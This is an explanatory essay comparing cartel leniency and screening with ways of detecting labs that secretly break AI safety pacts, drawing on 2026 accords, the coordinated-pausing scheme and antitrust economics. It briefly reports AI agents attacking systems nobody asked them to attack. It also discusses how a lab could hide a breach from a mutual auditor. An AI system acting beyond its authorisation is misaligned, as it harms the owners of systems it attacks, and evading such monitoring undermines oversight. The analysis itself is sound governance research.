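# Can Leniency Programmes and Public-Data Screens Expose Breaches of AI Safety Pacts?

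## What is an AI safety pact, and why compare it with a cartel?

An AI safety pact is an arrangement in which several labs accept limits or duties for the sake of safety, each expecting the others to do the same. Labs here are companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A pact might limit how fast they build new models, or specify what they must test before release or when they must stop work altogether. Labs compete hard, and any limit slows them down or costs them money, so a lab that only pretended to accept one would benefit from its rivals' restraint without restraining itself. Secretly breaking a pact while appearing to keep it is called defection.

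Competition authorities have long dealt with a related kind of secret. A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or restrict output. Its members hide it because it is illegal (in the United States, executives go to prison for it), and the customers who overpay seldom know. Besides waiting for complaints, authorities have two main ways of finding cartels. One is leniency, which waives or reduces the penalty for a wrongdoer that reports the offence. Full leniency for the first to report is also called amnesty. The other is the screen, a statistical test that searches available data for patterns more likely under wrongdoing than under normal conduct, such as suppliers with very different costs repeatedly submitting nearly identical bids.

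Whether either method could expose a defecting lab depends first on what the labs have promised, and to whom.

### Pledges, offers and agreements

AI labs' promises to hold back come in three kinds. In a parallel pledge, the weakest kind, several labs promise similar things, often on the same day, but each makes its promise to the public or to a government and owes nothing to the other labs. In a conditional offer, a lab promises to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. In a binding mutual agreement, the strongest kind, the labs have an obligation to one another to keep their promises, and someone can penalise a lab that breaks them.

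Parallel pledges have the longest history. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies, and that September it added eight more, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, and xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

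*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should oversee all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement and states no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

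The Accord's pledges got deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are still voluntary. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the Accord nonbinding but judged that the meeting added heft to it. One of the task force's leaders is the chairman of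 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

The Accord only just qualifies as a safety pact. It fits the definition because six rivals accepted the same duties in the same document, presumably each with the others in mind. But no signatory has a claim against another that fails to meet those duties. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so a company that neglected its controls would need fewer staff and face less delay, but wouldn't gain much of a lead over the others. The easiest parts to check are also the least informative. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but they will have a harder time finding out whether the auditor saw anything that mattered.

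Anthropic's waiting period goes further and is even less mutual. It concerns recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

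Amodei describes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as "voluntary and unilateral", a first step towards legislation that he would like to apply to everyone. He hopes rivals will copy good practice because recruits and customers reward it, and they may. For now, though, if Anthropic secretly cut its 14 days to three, it would deceive the public and its investors but break no agreement with OpenAI or Google, because none exists.

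The conditional offer came earlier, in June 2026, when Anthropic argued for a pause in frontier development, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a lab stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody else, possibly somebody less careful. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it, and the whole arrangement would have to be verifiable. Anthropic was describing the pact it would want more than firmly promising to enter one. By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, while still arguing for a slower pace.

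For one day in September, the labs came close to a common position. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing that labs slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government. The endorsements on social media resembled conditional offers with the conditions left out. None of the four had specified what compliance would involve, so nobody could say afterwards which of them had defected.

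No binding mutual agreement among the labs appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026, and such a pact so far exists only as a design. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Lifland (2026), responding to Amodei, goes further and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Governments would make that deal, and the labs would be subject to it.

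### Coordinated pausing

The most developed design is the five-step scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It sets out what labs should do when one of them discovers that a model has become dangerous.

Under this scheme, labs or outsiders working for them test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop novel biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses training, fine-tuning and deployment of that model, development and deployment of similar models, and publication of related research. It also restricts access to similar models already in use. The other labs learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a third party, and they pause work on similar models too, which makes the scheme a pact. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed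 and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sensibly be higher than the threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they do not define what counts as failing or when two models are similar. A lab that wanted to keep training could exploit either gap. For example, it could decide that its own model was not similar to the one that failed, and it might half believe this.

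The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who would notice a breach.

| Version | What obliges a lab to pause | Who monitors and enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | The other labs, through contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's agreement with one shared auditor | The auditor |
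| Required pausing | Law | A regulator that can investigate and fine |

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge, such as an employee or contractor, who reports wrongdoing. In the voluntary version, little besides whistleblowers would stop a lab from defecting successfully, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions. The contractual version is the binding mutual agreement in its pure form, and they doubt that labs would sign it. A lab could also decide to keep working and pay the fine. The labs would also have to police one another. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny of one lab by another was among the least popular proposals, scoring 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, although 93% of respondents thought that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. An agreement among competitors to stop work may also violate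 antitrust law.

They most favour a mutual auditor, a single organisation that tests every lab's models by the same standard, tells all the labs when a model fails, and decides when work may resume. Its access to the models also lets it check compliance, "at least to some extent". It could still miss a hidden breach, because it can test only the models a lab shows it, and a defecting lab would have a strong reason to show it models that comply.

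Something close to a test case has since occurred. Amodei's September essay discusses at length an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he argued that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. This is in spirit the third step of the scheme, though no contract obliged anyone to take it.

### What the cartel comparison gets right

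Members of a cartel and members of an AI safety pact are both tempted to break the agreement secretly while the others keep to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each earn 10 a year while both keep to the cartel price. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 16 a year until the other notices. The cartel then collapses into ordinary competition, and each earns 4. A firm caught after one year gains 6 once and then earns 6 less in every later year, so cheating is a bad choice if it expects to stay in business. If it is never caught, it gains 6 every year. The agreement therefore holds only where members can discover cheating reasonably fast, and cartels have worked to do this by exchanging sales figures and checking them.

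The same reasoning applies to AI labs, with a pause in place of the cartel price and position in the race in place of profit. If anything, the labs' problem is harder. A price-cutter's extra profit stops when its partner retaliates, but a lab that secretly spent six months training a better model still has that model after its rivals find out. If the model helps to build the next one, the lab's lead may keep growing. A pact therefore gains more than a cartel does from early detection, and less from late detection.

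### Where it runs backwards

Customers gain when a cartel falls apart, so an antitrust authority wants the members to distrust one another. Leniency was designed to create that distrust. Because any member could confess and go free, each has a reason to confess before the others do. Even if nobody confesses, the authority can count it as a success when mutual suspicion breaks up the cartel. By contrast, the monitor of a safety pact wants the agreement to last, so each lab must keep believing that the others are complying. A tool that works by spreading suspicion could therefore destroy the pact.

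A safety pact also differs from a cartel in what its members would hide. Cartel members hide the agreement, which is itself the offence, and cheating on it is ordinary competition that no authority punishes. A safety pact would normally be public, and the offence would be breaking it. A firm that seeks leniency therefore admits that it made a deal, whereas a lab that came forward would be admitting that it broke one. Many cartel screens flag firms whose behaviour is suspiciously alike, but a screen for breaches of a pact would have to pick out the one lab that had quietly stopped behaving like the rest.

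On this view, a pact's monitor most closely resembles the cartel's own enforcer, the member or trade association that checks whether anyone is selling more than its quota. The antitrust authority, by contrast, is trying to break the agreement. Its methods may still be useful to a pact, since a method for uncovering one kind of hidden fact may work on others. But leniency has been used to break up cartels, so its record there is not by itself evidence that it would hold a pact together.

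Even if the reversal did no harm, three differences between the two settings would remain.

A cartel has at least two guilty members, and each can convict the others by confessing. Members race to confess to the authority because they fear another member will do so first. A lab that breaches a safety pact usually does so alone. Its employees, contractors and suppliers may know what it is doing, but it has no accomplice among its rivals, so it is unclear whom it would be racing.

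AI safety pacts also differ from cartels in their penalties. Amnesty is valuable in proportion to the penalty it spares the confessing party, which for a cartel member can include prison for its managers. The Accord sets no penalty. Even under the contractual version of coordinated pausing, a lab that broke the agreement would risk only a sum of money, and it may value its lead at far more. Unless a defecting lab faced some other harm as serious as those cartel members face, amnesty would be worth little to it.

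Finally, outsiders can see more of a market than of AI development, which happens mostly inside companies. Prices are often visible to any buyer, and a public body that runs a tender holds every losing bid as well as the winning one. To check the 14-day waiting period from outside, one would need to know the day a new model was finished and what Anthropic's engineers used it for over the next two weeks, and a company normally has no reason to publish either. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab, and calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

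## How does leniency for the first to confess expose cartels, and how well does it work?

Leniency needs no embedded evaluator, because a cartel member brings the evidence to the authority. The authority only has to make confessing more attractive than keeping quiet.

The United States started its leniency programme in 1978 and widened it in 1993. Most competition authorities have since copied it. In *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, the OECD counts such programmes in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions it surveys.

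### The American rules

In the United States, individuals convicted of price-fixing face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and companies a fine of up to $100 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The Justice Department's Antitrust Division prosecutes these cases. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, explains how a company can avoid charges.

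A company that finds signs of its own guilt starts by asking for a marker, which holds its place in the queue. Its lawyers must name the company, identify the industry or product, and describe the conduct in general terms. While the company holds the marker, no other member of the cartel can get one. The company then investigates itself and hands over evidence. If the evidence is good enough, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the Division has finished prosecuting everyone else, so the company has to keep helping until then. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, who leads the Division's criminal enforcement, urged companies to ask for a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, without waiting to finish an internal investigation.

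The US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division gives its best terms, called Type A leniency, to a company that reports a cartel before the Division has begun an investigation or heard of the cartel from anyone else. Since 2022, the company has also had to report promptly once it discovers the offence, according to the Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*. It must confess as a company rather than through separate confessions by a few employees, cooperate fully, try to repay the people it harmed, and improve its compliance programme. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or clearly led or started it, does not qualify.

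Type B leniency is for a company that comes forward later, often when an investigation is already under way. The company must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it. It escapes charges as it would under Type A, but the Division decides whether to protect its current directors, officers and employees who cooperate, who would automatically escape prosecution under Type A. Individuals can also apply for themselves, but only before any investigation begins.

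The second company to confess gets no leniency. It may still get better treatment if it cooperates early and fully (Petkoski, Modell and colleagues, *Cartels 2025*, 2025), but it has no right to avoid prosecution.

### The European rules

The European Commission can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone, and it rewards more than one confessor. The first company to report receives full immunity from fines if its evidence lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or prove the cartel. According to the Commission's *Leniency*, the next company to help has its fine cut by 30% to 50%, the one after it by 20% to 30%, and any others by up to 20%.

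These later applicants must bring evidence of "significant added value", meaning that it strengthens the case beyond what the Commission already has. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) explains that notes taken at a cartel meeting are worth more than travel records showing that someone was in the right city, and that documents from the time are worth more than later recollections. The Commission ranks companies by the order in which they supply useful evidence, which may differ from the order in which they applied. It tends to be generous within each band. By September 2022, 74% of companies in the top band had received a reduction of at least 40%.

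An applicant must stop taking part in the cartel, but the Commission may let it continue in a limited way if a sudden absence from meetings would alert the other members before an inspection. The applicant must not destroy evidence or tell its partners that it has applied. The Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the tobacco processor Deltafina, which had told its fellow cartel members about its application. A company that coerced others cannot receive immunity, but the Commission has never refused an applicant on that ground.

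Much of the procedure is meant to make companies feel safe enough to come forward. Lawyers can describe a case without naming their client, or submit a list of the evidence the client would provide if it applied. The Commission routinely grants markers, usually for a month. The reward can be very large. Immunity applicants avoided about €10 billion in fines over roughly 16 years from 2006, according to PYMNTS's *Companies that alerted the EU to cartels dodged 10B in fines*. One applicant in a recent cartel case over car starter batteries avoided $1.13 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

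### Why a firm would confess

Suppose two firms run a cartel. Each would pay a fine of 100 if convicted. The authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel unaided, and the cartel's future profits are worth 30 to each firm. Only the first to confess goes free, as in the United States, and a confession ends the cartel.

If both firms stay silent, each expects 30 − 10 = 20. If only one confesses, it pays no fine and earns nothing more from the cartel, so it ends with 0, while its partner loses 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of confessing first and paying nothing or confessing second and paying 100, so each loses 50 on average.

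| One firm's expected result | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 20 | −100 |
| Firm confesses | 0 | −50 |

Silence by both firms is stable because a firm that confessed would get 0 instead of 20. Confession by both is also stable because a firm that stayed silent would lose 100 instead of 50. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

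Confessing can be a firm's better choice even if it thinks its partner will probably stay silent. If it puts the chance that its partner will confess at *q*, silence is worth 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q* and confession is worth −50*q*, so confession is better once *q* passes two-sevenths, or about 29%. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would lose 100 for certain, so neither firm would ever confess.

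Suppose the authority gets better at finding cartels without a confession. If its chance of success is *p*, silence by both firms is worth 30 − 100*p* to each. Once *p* passes 30%, that is less than the 0 a firm gets by confessing alone, so even a firm that trusts its partner completely is better off confessing. Confession by both is then the only stable outcome.

So two forces push a firm to confess: fear of the authority and distrust of the partner. Each makes the other stronger. At a 20% chance of detection, firms that fully trusted each other would still keep quiet, but a 17% suspicion of betrayal would now be enough to make one confess, down from 29%. If the authority never caught anyone unaided, "both confess" would remain stable on paper, but it is hard to see what would start the panic. (A lab that broke a safety pact alone would feel only the first force.)

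The European discounts change the numbers. If the second firm to confess paid half its fine, two firms that both rushed in would lose 25 each on average, and a 21% suspicion would be enough. More firms would confess, but belonging to a cartel would also cost less. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) warns that very generous reductions for every member could bring in many applications yet encourage firms to form cartels.

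The example leaves out the temptation to undercut the cartel price, which much of the theory is about. Motta and Polo began that literature in 2003. Spagnolo (2004) and Harrington (2008) pointed out that leniency makes cheating more attractive. A firm that undercuts its partners normally still risks a fine for having taken part in the cartel. With leniency, it can cut its price and report the cartel at the same time, gaining sales and paying no fine. Harrington called this the deviator amnesty effect. But leniency can also help a cartel hold together. Members can punish a cheater by reporting the cartel, and leniency lowers the fine for whoever reports first. If all the members know this, they may be less likely to cheat. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

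### What the evidence shows

Enforcers have little doubt that leniency works. Glad's speech *Old Crime, New Code* credited it with detecting more international cartels than any other tool in the Division's criminal enforcement. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* describes an unprecedented number of detected cartels after the American reforms, along with much higher fines and prison terms for executives from several countries. Lapenta's 2023 background note for the OECD, *The future of leniency programmes*, cites a survey of member countries in which leniency accounted for about half of detected cartels in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand, and 80% in the EU.

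These figures count only the cartels that authorities caught. A successful programme should also leave fewer cartels uncaught, and nobody can count those directly.

The best-known attempt to get round this problem is Miller (2009), *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*. Miller studied every indictment and information report (the documents that open a criminal case) that the Justice Department issued for cartels over 20 years spanning the 1993 reform. He reasoned that better detection should raise discoveries at once, because the authority would catch more of the existing cartels, and that deterrence should reduce them later, as fewer new cartels formed. Lapenta recounts that Miller found this pattern, with discoveries jumping when the new policy arrived and then quickly dropping back to their earlier level. The result survived controls for the business cycle, the Division's budget and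 its fines.

To illustrate the inference, suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10% of them a year, so it discovers 10. Leniency doubles the rate to 20%, and discoveries rise to 20. If discoveries later fall back to 10 while the rate stays at 20%, only 50 cartels remain. But discoveries would also fall to 10 if there were still 100 cartels and the authority had become less effective, finding only 10% again. Miller's conclusion depends on a model of how cartels form and collapse, and on the assumption that the cartels an authority discovers resemble those it misses. His data are consistent with deterrence but do not prove it. Brenner used similar methods on the EU's 1996 programme and found no significant increase in deterrence, though his data ended in 2003, too early to say much about the programme's 2002 revision.

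### Cartels in the laboratory

An experiment avoids the counting problem because the researchers can see every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues put people in anonymous pairs, where each person played a firm and set prices between 0 and 12 over many rounds. With ordinary competition, both firms should charge 3 and earn 100 each. If both charged 9, they would earn 180 each. But a player who secretly dropped to 7 while the partner stayed at 9 would earn 296, and the partner would earn 20.

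Bigoni and colleagues ran a game in which two players could form a cartel by opening a communication window and agreeing on a price before each chose their own. The agreement was not binding. There were four sets of rules, and each player played under only one. In the first, cartels were legal. In the second, they carried a fine and a fixed chance of detection each round. The third added leniency for the first player to report, and the fourth paid that player a reward out of the partner's fine. Players could report either before or after their partner saw their price, so they could break the agreement and report the cartel in one move.

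Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices inside the cartels that formed. This was because players reported to the authority any partners who cheated, even though they were fined too. Overall, prices were higher than when cartels were legal.

Leniency reduced the number of cartels more than fines alone did and led to lower average prices. After a player had cheated and reported, the pair almost never formed another cartel. But average prices were no lower than when cartels were legal, because the cartels that survived were more stable. Players seem to have stayed loyal because they expected very low prices after a betrayal. Only rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level. Players offered rewards still formed some cartels, mostly to report their partner and collect the reward.

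Results from other experiments are more consistent on deterrence than on prices. Hinloopen and Soetevent, whose subjects played in fixed groups of three, found that leniency reduced both cartels and prices and made the surviving cartels less stable. But cartels re-formed after conviction about as often as without leniency. Bigoni and colleagues attribute part of the difference from their own results to timing, because their players could report before prices became known. All these studies simplify a great deal, generally using students as subjects. In the Bigoni experiment, the fine was also the same however long a cartel had lasted or however much it had earned. The studies show that leniency can deter cartels, but they are weaker evidence of how much it deters real companies.

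Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. A recent European case followed the same order. In November 2026 the European Commission fined the world's three largest fragrance producers, Firmenich, Givaudan and International Flavors & Fragrances, a total of €471.9 million for exchanging prices and other secrets about their dealings with major customers. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026), the Commission opened the case on its own initiative and raided the companies in March 2023, four years after the cartel began. All three applied for leniency after the raids.

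In such cases leniency produces useful evidence about a cartel that the authority already suspects, but it doesn't uncover the cartel. Many other cases do begin with a leniency application. In 2025 these included two of the Commission's three cartel cases and all three of Britain's, according to A&O Shearman. But companies often wait to apply until they have something to fear, as the two-firm example would predict.

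### Why applications fell

Since the mid-2010s companies have come forward less often. Lapenta found that leniency applications in 51 jurisdictions fell by 65% between 2015 and 2021, and by 58% in OECD members alone. The pandemic explains part of this, because inspectors could not carry out raids and companies had less to fear. But the average number of applications in 2019 was already 42% below the 2015 average.

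Applications have since partly recovered. The OECD counted 201 in 2021, 248 in 2022 and 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). They fell again in 2024. The table below gives a rough level for each year, calculated by multiplying together the yearly changes in the OECD's ten-year survey, which leaves out the United States.

| Year | Change on previous year | Approximate level (2015 = 100) |
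|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

On this reckoning, applications in 2024 were still more than a third below their 2015 level.

One explanation is that leniency worked so well that fewer cartels remain to confess, which Lapenta considers too optimistic. Some studies in the EU and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has barely changed in decades, though they too rest on strong assumptions.

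More worryingly, leniency may have weakened the threat of detection it depends on. Leniency cases arrive with a witness and documents, so an authority with limited staff will naturally spend its time on them and start fewer investigations of its own. In Harrington and Chang's model, leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority's other detection work stays as strong as before, but it can reduce or increase the number if leniency cases crowd out that work. In the two-firm example, firms would do better to confess if the authority had a 35% chance of finding the cartel. If it moved its investigators onto leniency cases and the chance fell to 10%, firms would do better to stay silent, and leniency applications would stop. This risk is one reason authorities are investing again in raids and in screens that can find cartels without a confession.

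### Do damages suits scare confessors away?

Leniency protects a company from the authority's penalties, but anyone who overpaid can still sue it. The company that confessed is an easy first target. It has admitted the offence and has little reason to appeal, so the authority's decision against it becomes final while its former partners are still appealing. European countries made such suits easier in the mid-2010s, just as leniency applications were falling.

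The two-firm example shows how damages could discourage confession. Suppose customers also win damages of 30 from any convicted firm, including one that confesses. Confessing first then costs 30 instead of nothing. Silence by both is worth 30 − 130*p*, so it beats confession until the chance of detection reaches 46%, compared with 30% without the lawsuits.

Lawmakers have responded by protecting companies that confess. American law normally makes a cartel member pay three times the harm it caused, but since 2004 a successful leniency applicant has had to pay only for the harm itself. In the example, this would cut its bill from 30 to 10 and lower the threshold to 31%, almost its original level. In the EU, a company with immunity generally has to compensate only its own customers and suppliers, unless the other cartel members cannot pay the rest. Courts there also may not order anyone to disclose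 its leniency statement.

The evidence that lawsuits caused the decline in leniency applications is weaker than the theory. Lapenta studied nine European countries that had recently made private suits easier. Most saw fewer applications afterwards, but in some the fall had begun earlier. The United States saw a similar decline without changing its rules on damages. In a 2021 experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, applications dropped noticeably when private suits became possible, but the drop was not statistically significant. Lawsuits can also encourage confessions, because a customer that sues without waiting for the authority may expose a cartel the authority has missed, which gives other cartels another reason to confess. Lapenta concludes that no single cause explains the decline and lists other causes, including the cost of applying separately to many authorities and the growing complexity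 of cases.

### Do only dying cartels confess?

The same arithmetic leads to a common objection, that leniency exposes cartels that are about to collapse anyway. In the example, members who each expect future profits of 30 stay silent, because that exceeds the expected fine of 10. If new competitors cut those profits to 5, silence is worth −5 and both members rush to confess. By then, customers have paid most of the overcharge. Detection that late would be even less useful to a safety pact.

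Even confessions made only at the end of a cartel can deter firms from forming one. Suppose the fine is 100 and each of two firms would earn 60 during the cartel's good years and nothing afterwards. Without leniency, each faces an expected fine of 10 at the end, so the cartel is worth 50 to each firm. With leniency, each knows that once the profits run out, neither will have a reason to stay silent and both will race to confess, at an average cost of 50 each. The cartel is then worth only 10 to each. If the fine were 150, the race would cost each firm 75 on average, and they would do better never to form the cartel. Without leniency, it would still be worth 45 to each.

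This reply works only if the fine is large compared with what the cartel earned, and if the firms think that far ahead when they agree on prices. Bigoni and colleagues found some support for it, since their players formed fewer cartels under leniency from the outset. Executives who expect to change jobs before the profits run out may be less careful, unless they face prison themselves.

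## What happens to the race to confess when one lab breaks the pact alone?

The two-firm example can be changed to have a single lab in place of the two firms. The lab has secretly broken a safety pact and is still doing so. As before, the penalty is 100, the pact's monitor has a 10% chance of discovering the breach unaided, and the lab's future gains are 30 if it carries on. Staying silent is worth 30 − 10 = 20. Confessing under full amnesty brings no penalty but ends the breach, so it is worth 0.

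In the cartel, a firm did better to confess once it saw a 29% chance that its partner would. A lab that breaks the pact alone has no partner who might confess, so it does better to stay silent unless it sees more than a 30% chance of being caught by the monitor, a rival or one of its own employees. Doubling the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% would make a cartel member quicker to confess, but the lab would still stay silent. Below 30%, amnesty makes no difference to the lab unless the monitor adds a reward.

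### What should a lone confessor pay?

Economists had a theory of self-reporting, or confession by a lone offender, before they had much theory about leniency for cartels. In Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 model, as described in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018), an offender who confesses pays slightly less than the penalty it could expect if it kept quiet.

Suppose a lab skipped a test that the pact requires, released the model anyway, and has already gained all it will from doing so. With a fine of 100 and a 10% chance of discovery, the lab will pay 10 on average if it stays silent. If the monitor charges confessors 9.9, the lab should confess. The lower fine deters labs from skipping the test almost as much as before, and the monitor no longer has to investigate labs that report themselves.

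Full amnesty for confessing would remove the deterrent. Suppose skipping a test gains the lab 8. With no leniency, the lab expects to lose 2 overall by skipping the test, so it runs it. With full amnesty, it can skip the test, confess and keep the whole 8. If the penalty for confessing is 9.9, the lab loses 1.9 by skipping and confessing, so it is again better off running the test.

Amnesty affects a cartel differently from a lab that breaks the pact alone. Only the first cartel member to confess goes free, so each firm has to worry that another will confess before it does. A lone lab always wins the race because it has no accomplice who could confess first.

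The contrast is sharper in a 2004 model by Feess and Walzl, which Landeo and Spier also summarise. In this model of two-member criminal teams, a member gets immunity if only one confesses, but almost no leniency if both do. Take a finished offence with the same fine of 100 and the same 10% chance of discovery. If the partner stays silent, confessing costs nothing and silence costs 10 on average. If the partner confesses, confessing costs perhaps 99 and silence costs 100. Confessing is better either way, so both confess and pay 99. People who foresee this have a strong reason not to offend together, unless they can trust each other to keep quiet. But a lab that breaks the pact alone has no partner who could also confess, so the same rule would give it immunity whenever it confessed.

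Landeo and Spier study a rule closer to real leniency programmes, in which the discount depends on an offender's place in the queue to confess. They find that the race to confess raises the chance of detection without costing the authority more, so expected fines rise and fewer people offend. For lone offenders, Kaplow and Shavell's scheme mainly saves the authority money and doesn't deter much more than its own inspectors already did.

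The scheme also fits finished breaches better than continuing ones. In the opening example, the lab would give up future gains of 30 by confessing, so it would stay silent even if there were no fine. The monitor would have to pay it 20 to come forward, and paying labs to confess their own breaches would encourage more breaches. Secretly training a model is more like a continuing breach, because the lab goes on benefiting after training ends, for as long as it uses the model.

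### Early clean-up, and late confession

When an offence might be dangerous, self-reporting has a more important benefit than saving money on inspectors. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that offenders who report always clean up, while those who keep quiet do so only if an authority catches them. If a monitor finds one silent breach in ten, the other nine never get fixed.

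For a lab, remedying the breach might mean running the skipped test, locking the model away, or delaying its next release by the time the breach saved. Deleting a secretly trained model would not erase what the engineers had learned from it, which is another reason to want an early confession.

Innes adds that an authority can raise the penalty for silence at no cost, since in theory everyone reports and nobody pays it. If the fine for silence rose from 100 to 300, silence would cost 30 on average, and the monitor could charge confessors just under 30 without hiring more inspectors. It is unclear whether a pact could make any lab pay 300.

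These calculations all assume that the lab knows no more than the monitor about its chances of being caught. In practice a lab would learn more after the breach. For example, an auditor might ask for an incriminating file, or might finish the audit satisfied. Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model offenders who learn privately, after the offence, how likely the authority is to catch them, and who can wait until then to decide whether to confess.

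Suppose the lab's chance of discovery turns out to be either 2% or 18%, with even odds, so the average is still 10%. If confessing costs 9.9, the lab stays silent at 2%, for an expected cost of 2, and confesses at 18%. Its average cost falls to about 6, so skipping a test to gain 8 is profitable again. To bring the average back to about 10, the monitor would have to charge confessors almost 18. Feess and Walzl find more generally that, at least when offenders' chances of discovery are spread evenly, the discount should be smaller the more those chances differ. But with a smaller discount fewer labs confess, and the monitor hears nothing from those with a low chance of discovery.

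### Breaches with accomplices

The argument so far assumes that labs defect alone, but they may collude. Under the coordinated pausing scheme, a lab must pause if its model resembles one that has failed a test elsewhere. Two labs could privately agree to claim that their own models don't resemble the failed one, and to back each other up if anyone asked. Both would then be guilty, and each could give evidence to convict the other, so the two-firm example would apply unchanged.

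Joint breaches seem less likely than solo ones. A lab that defects wants a lead, and a partner that keeps pace would reduce it. Each lab would also have to trust a competitor with a secret that could ruin it. As Spagnolo observes of cartels, any member could run away with the money, so the members need a way to stop one another.

If two labs did conspire, the first to confess could prove that they had an understanding but might know little about what the other lab then trained. Landeo and Spier's analysis supports offering the second confessor a smaller discount when the first confessor's evidence may not be enough to convict its partner. The European Commission has a similar policy.

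A pact's designers should still consider lone and joint breaches together. *Should Leniency for Collective Acts Be Extended to Individual Crimes?* (Baumann, 2020) adds solo offences to Landeo and Spier's model. In this extended model, leniency for group offences is less effective and may increase solo offences, because offenders who distrust their partners can act alone. Reducing penalties for lone offenders that report themselves restores the policy's original effect. A pact that copied cartel leniency but left out lone defectors might push labs towards lone breaches, which are the hardest to find.

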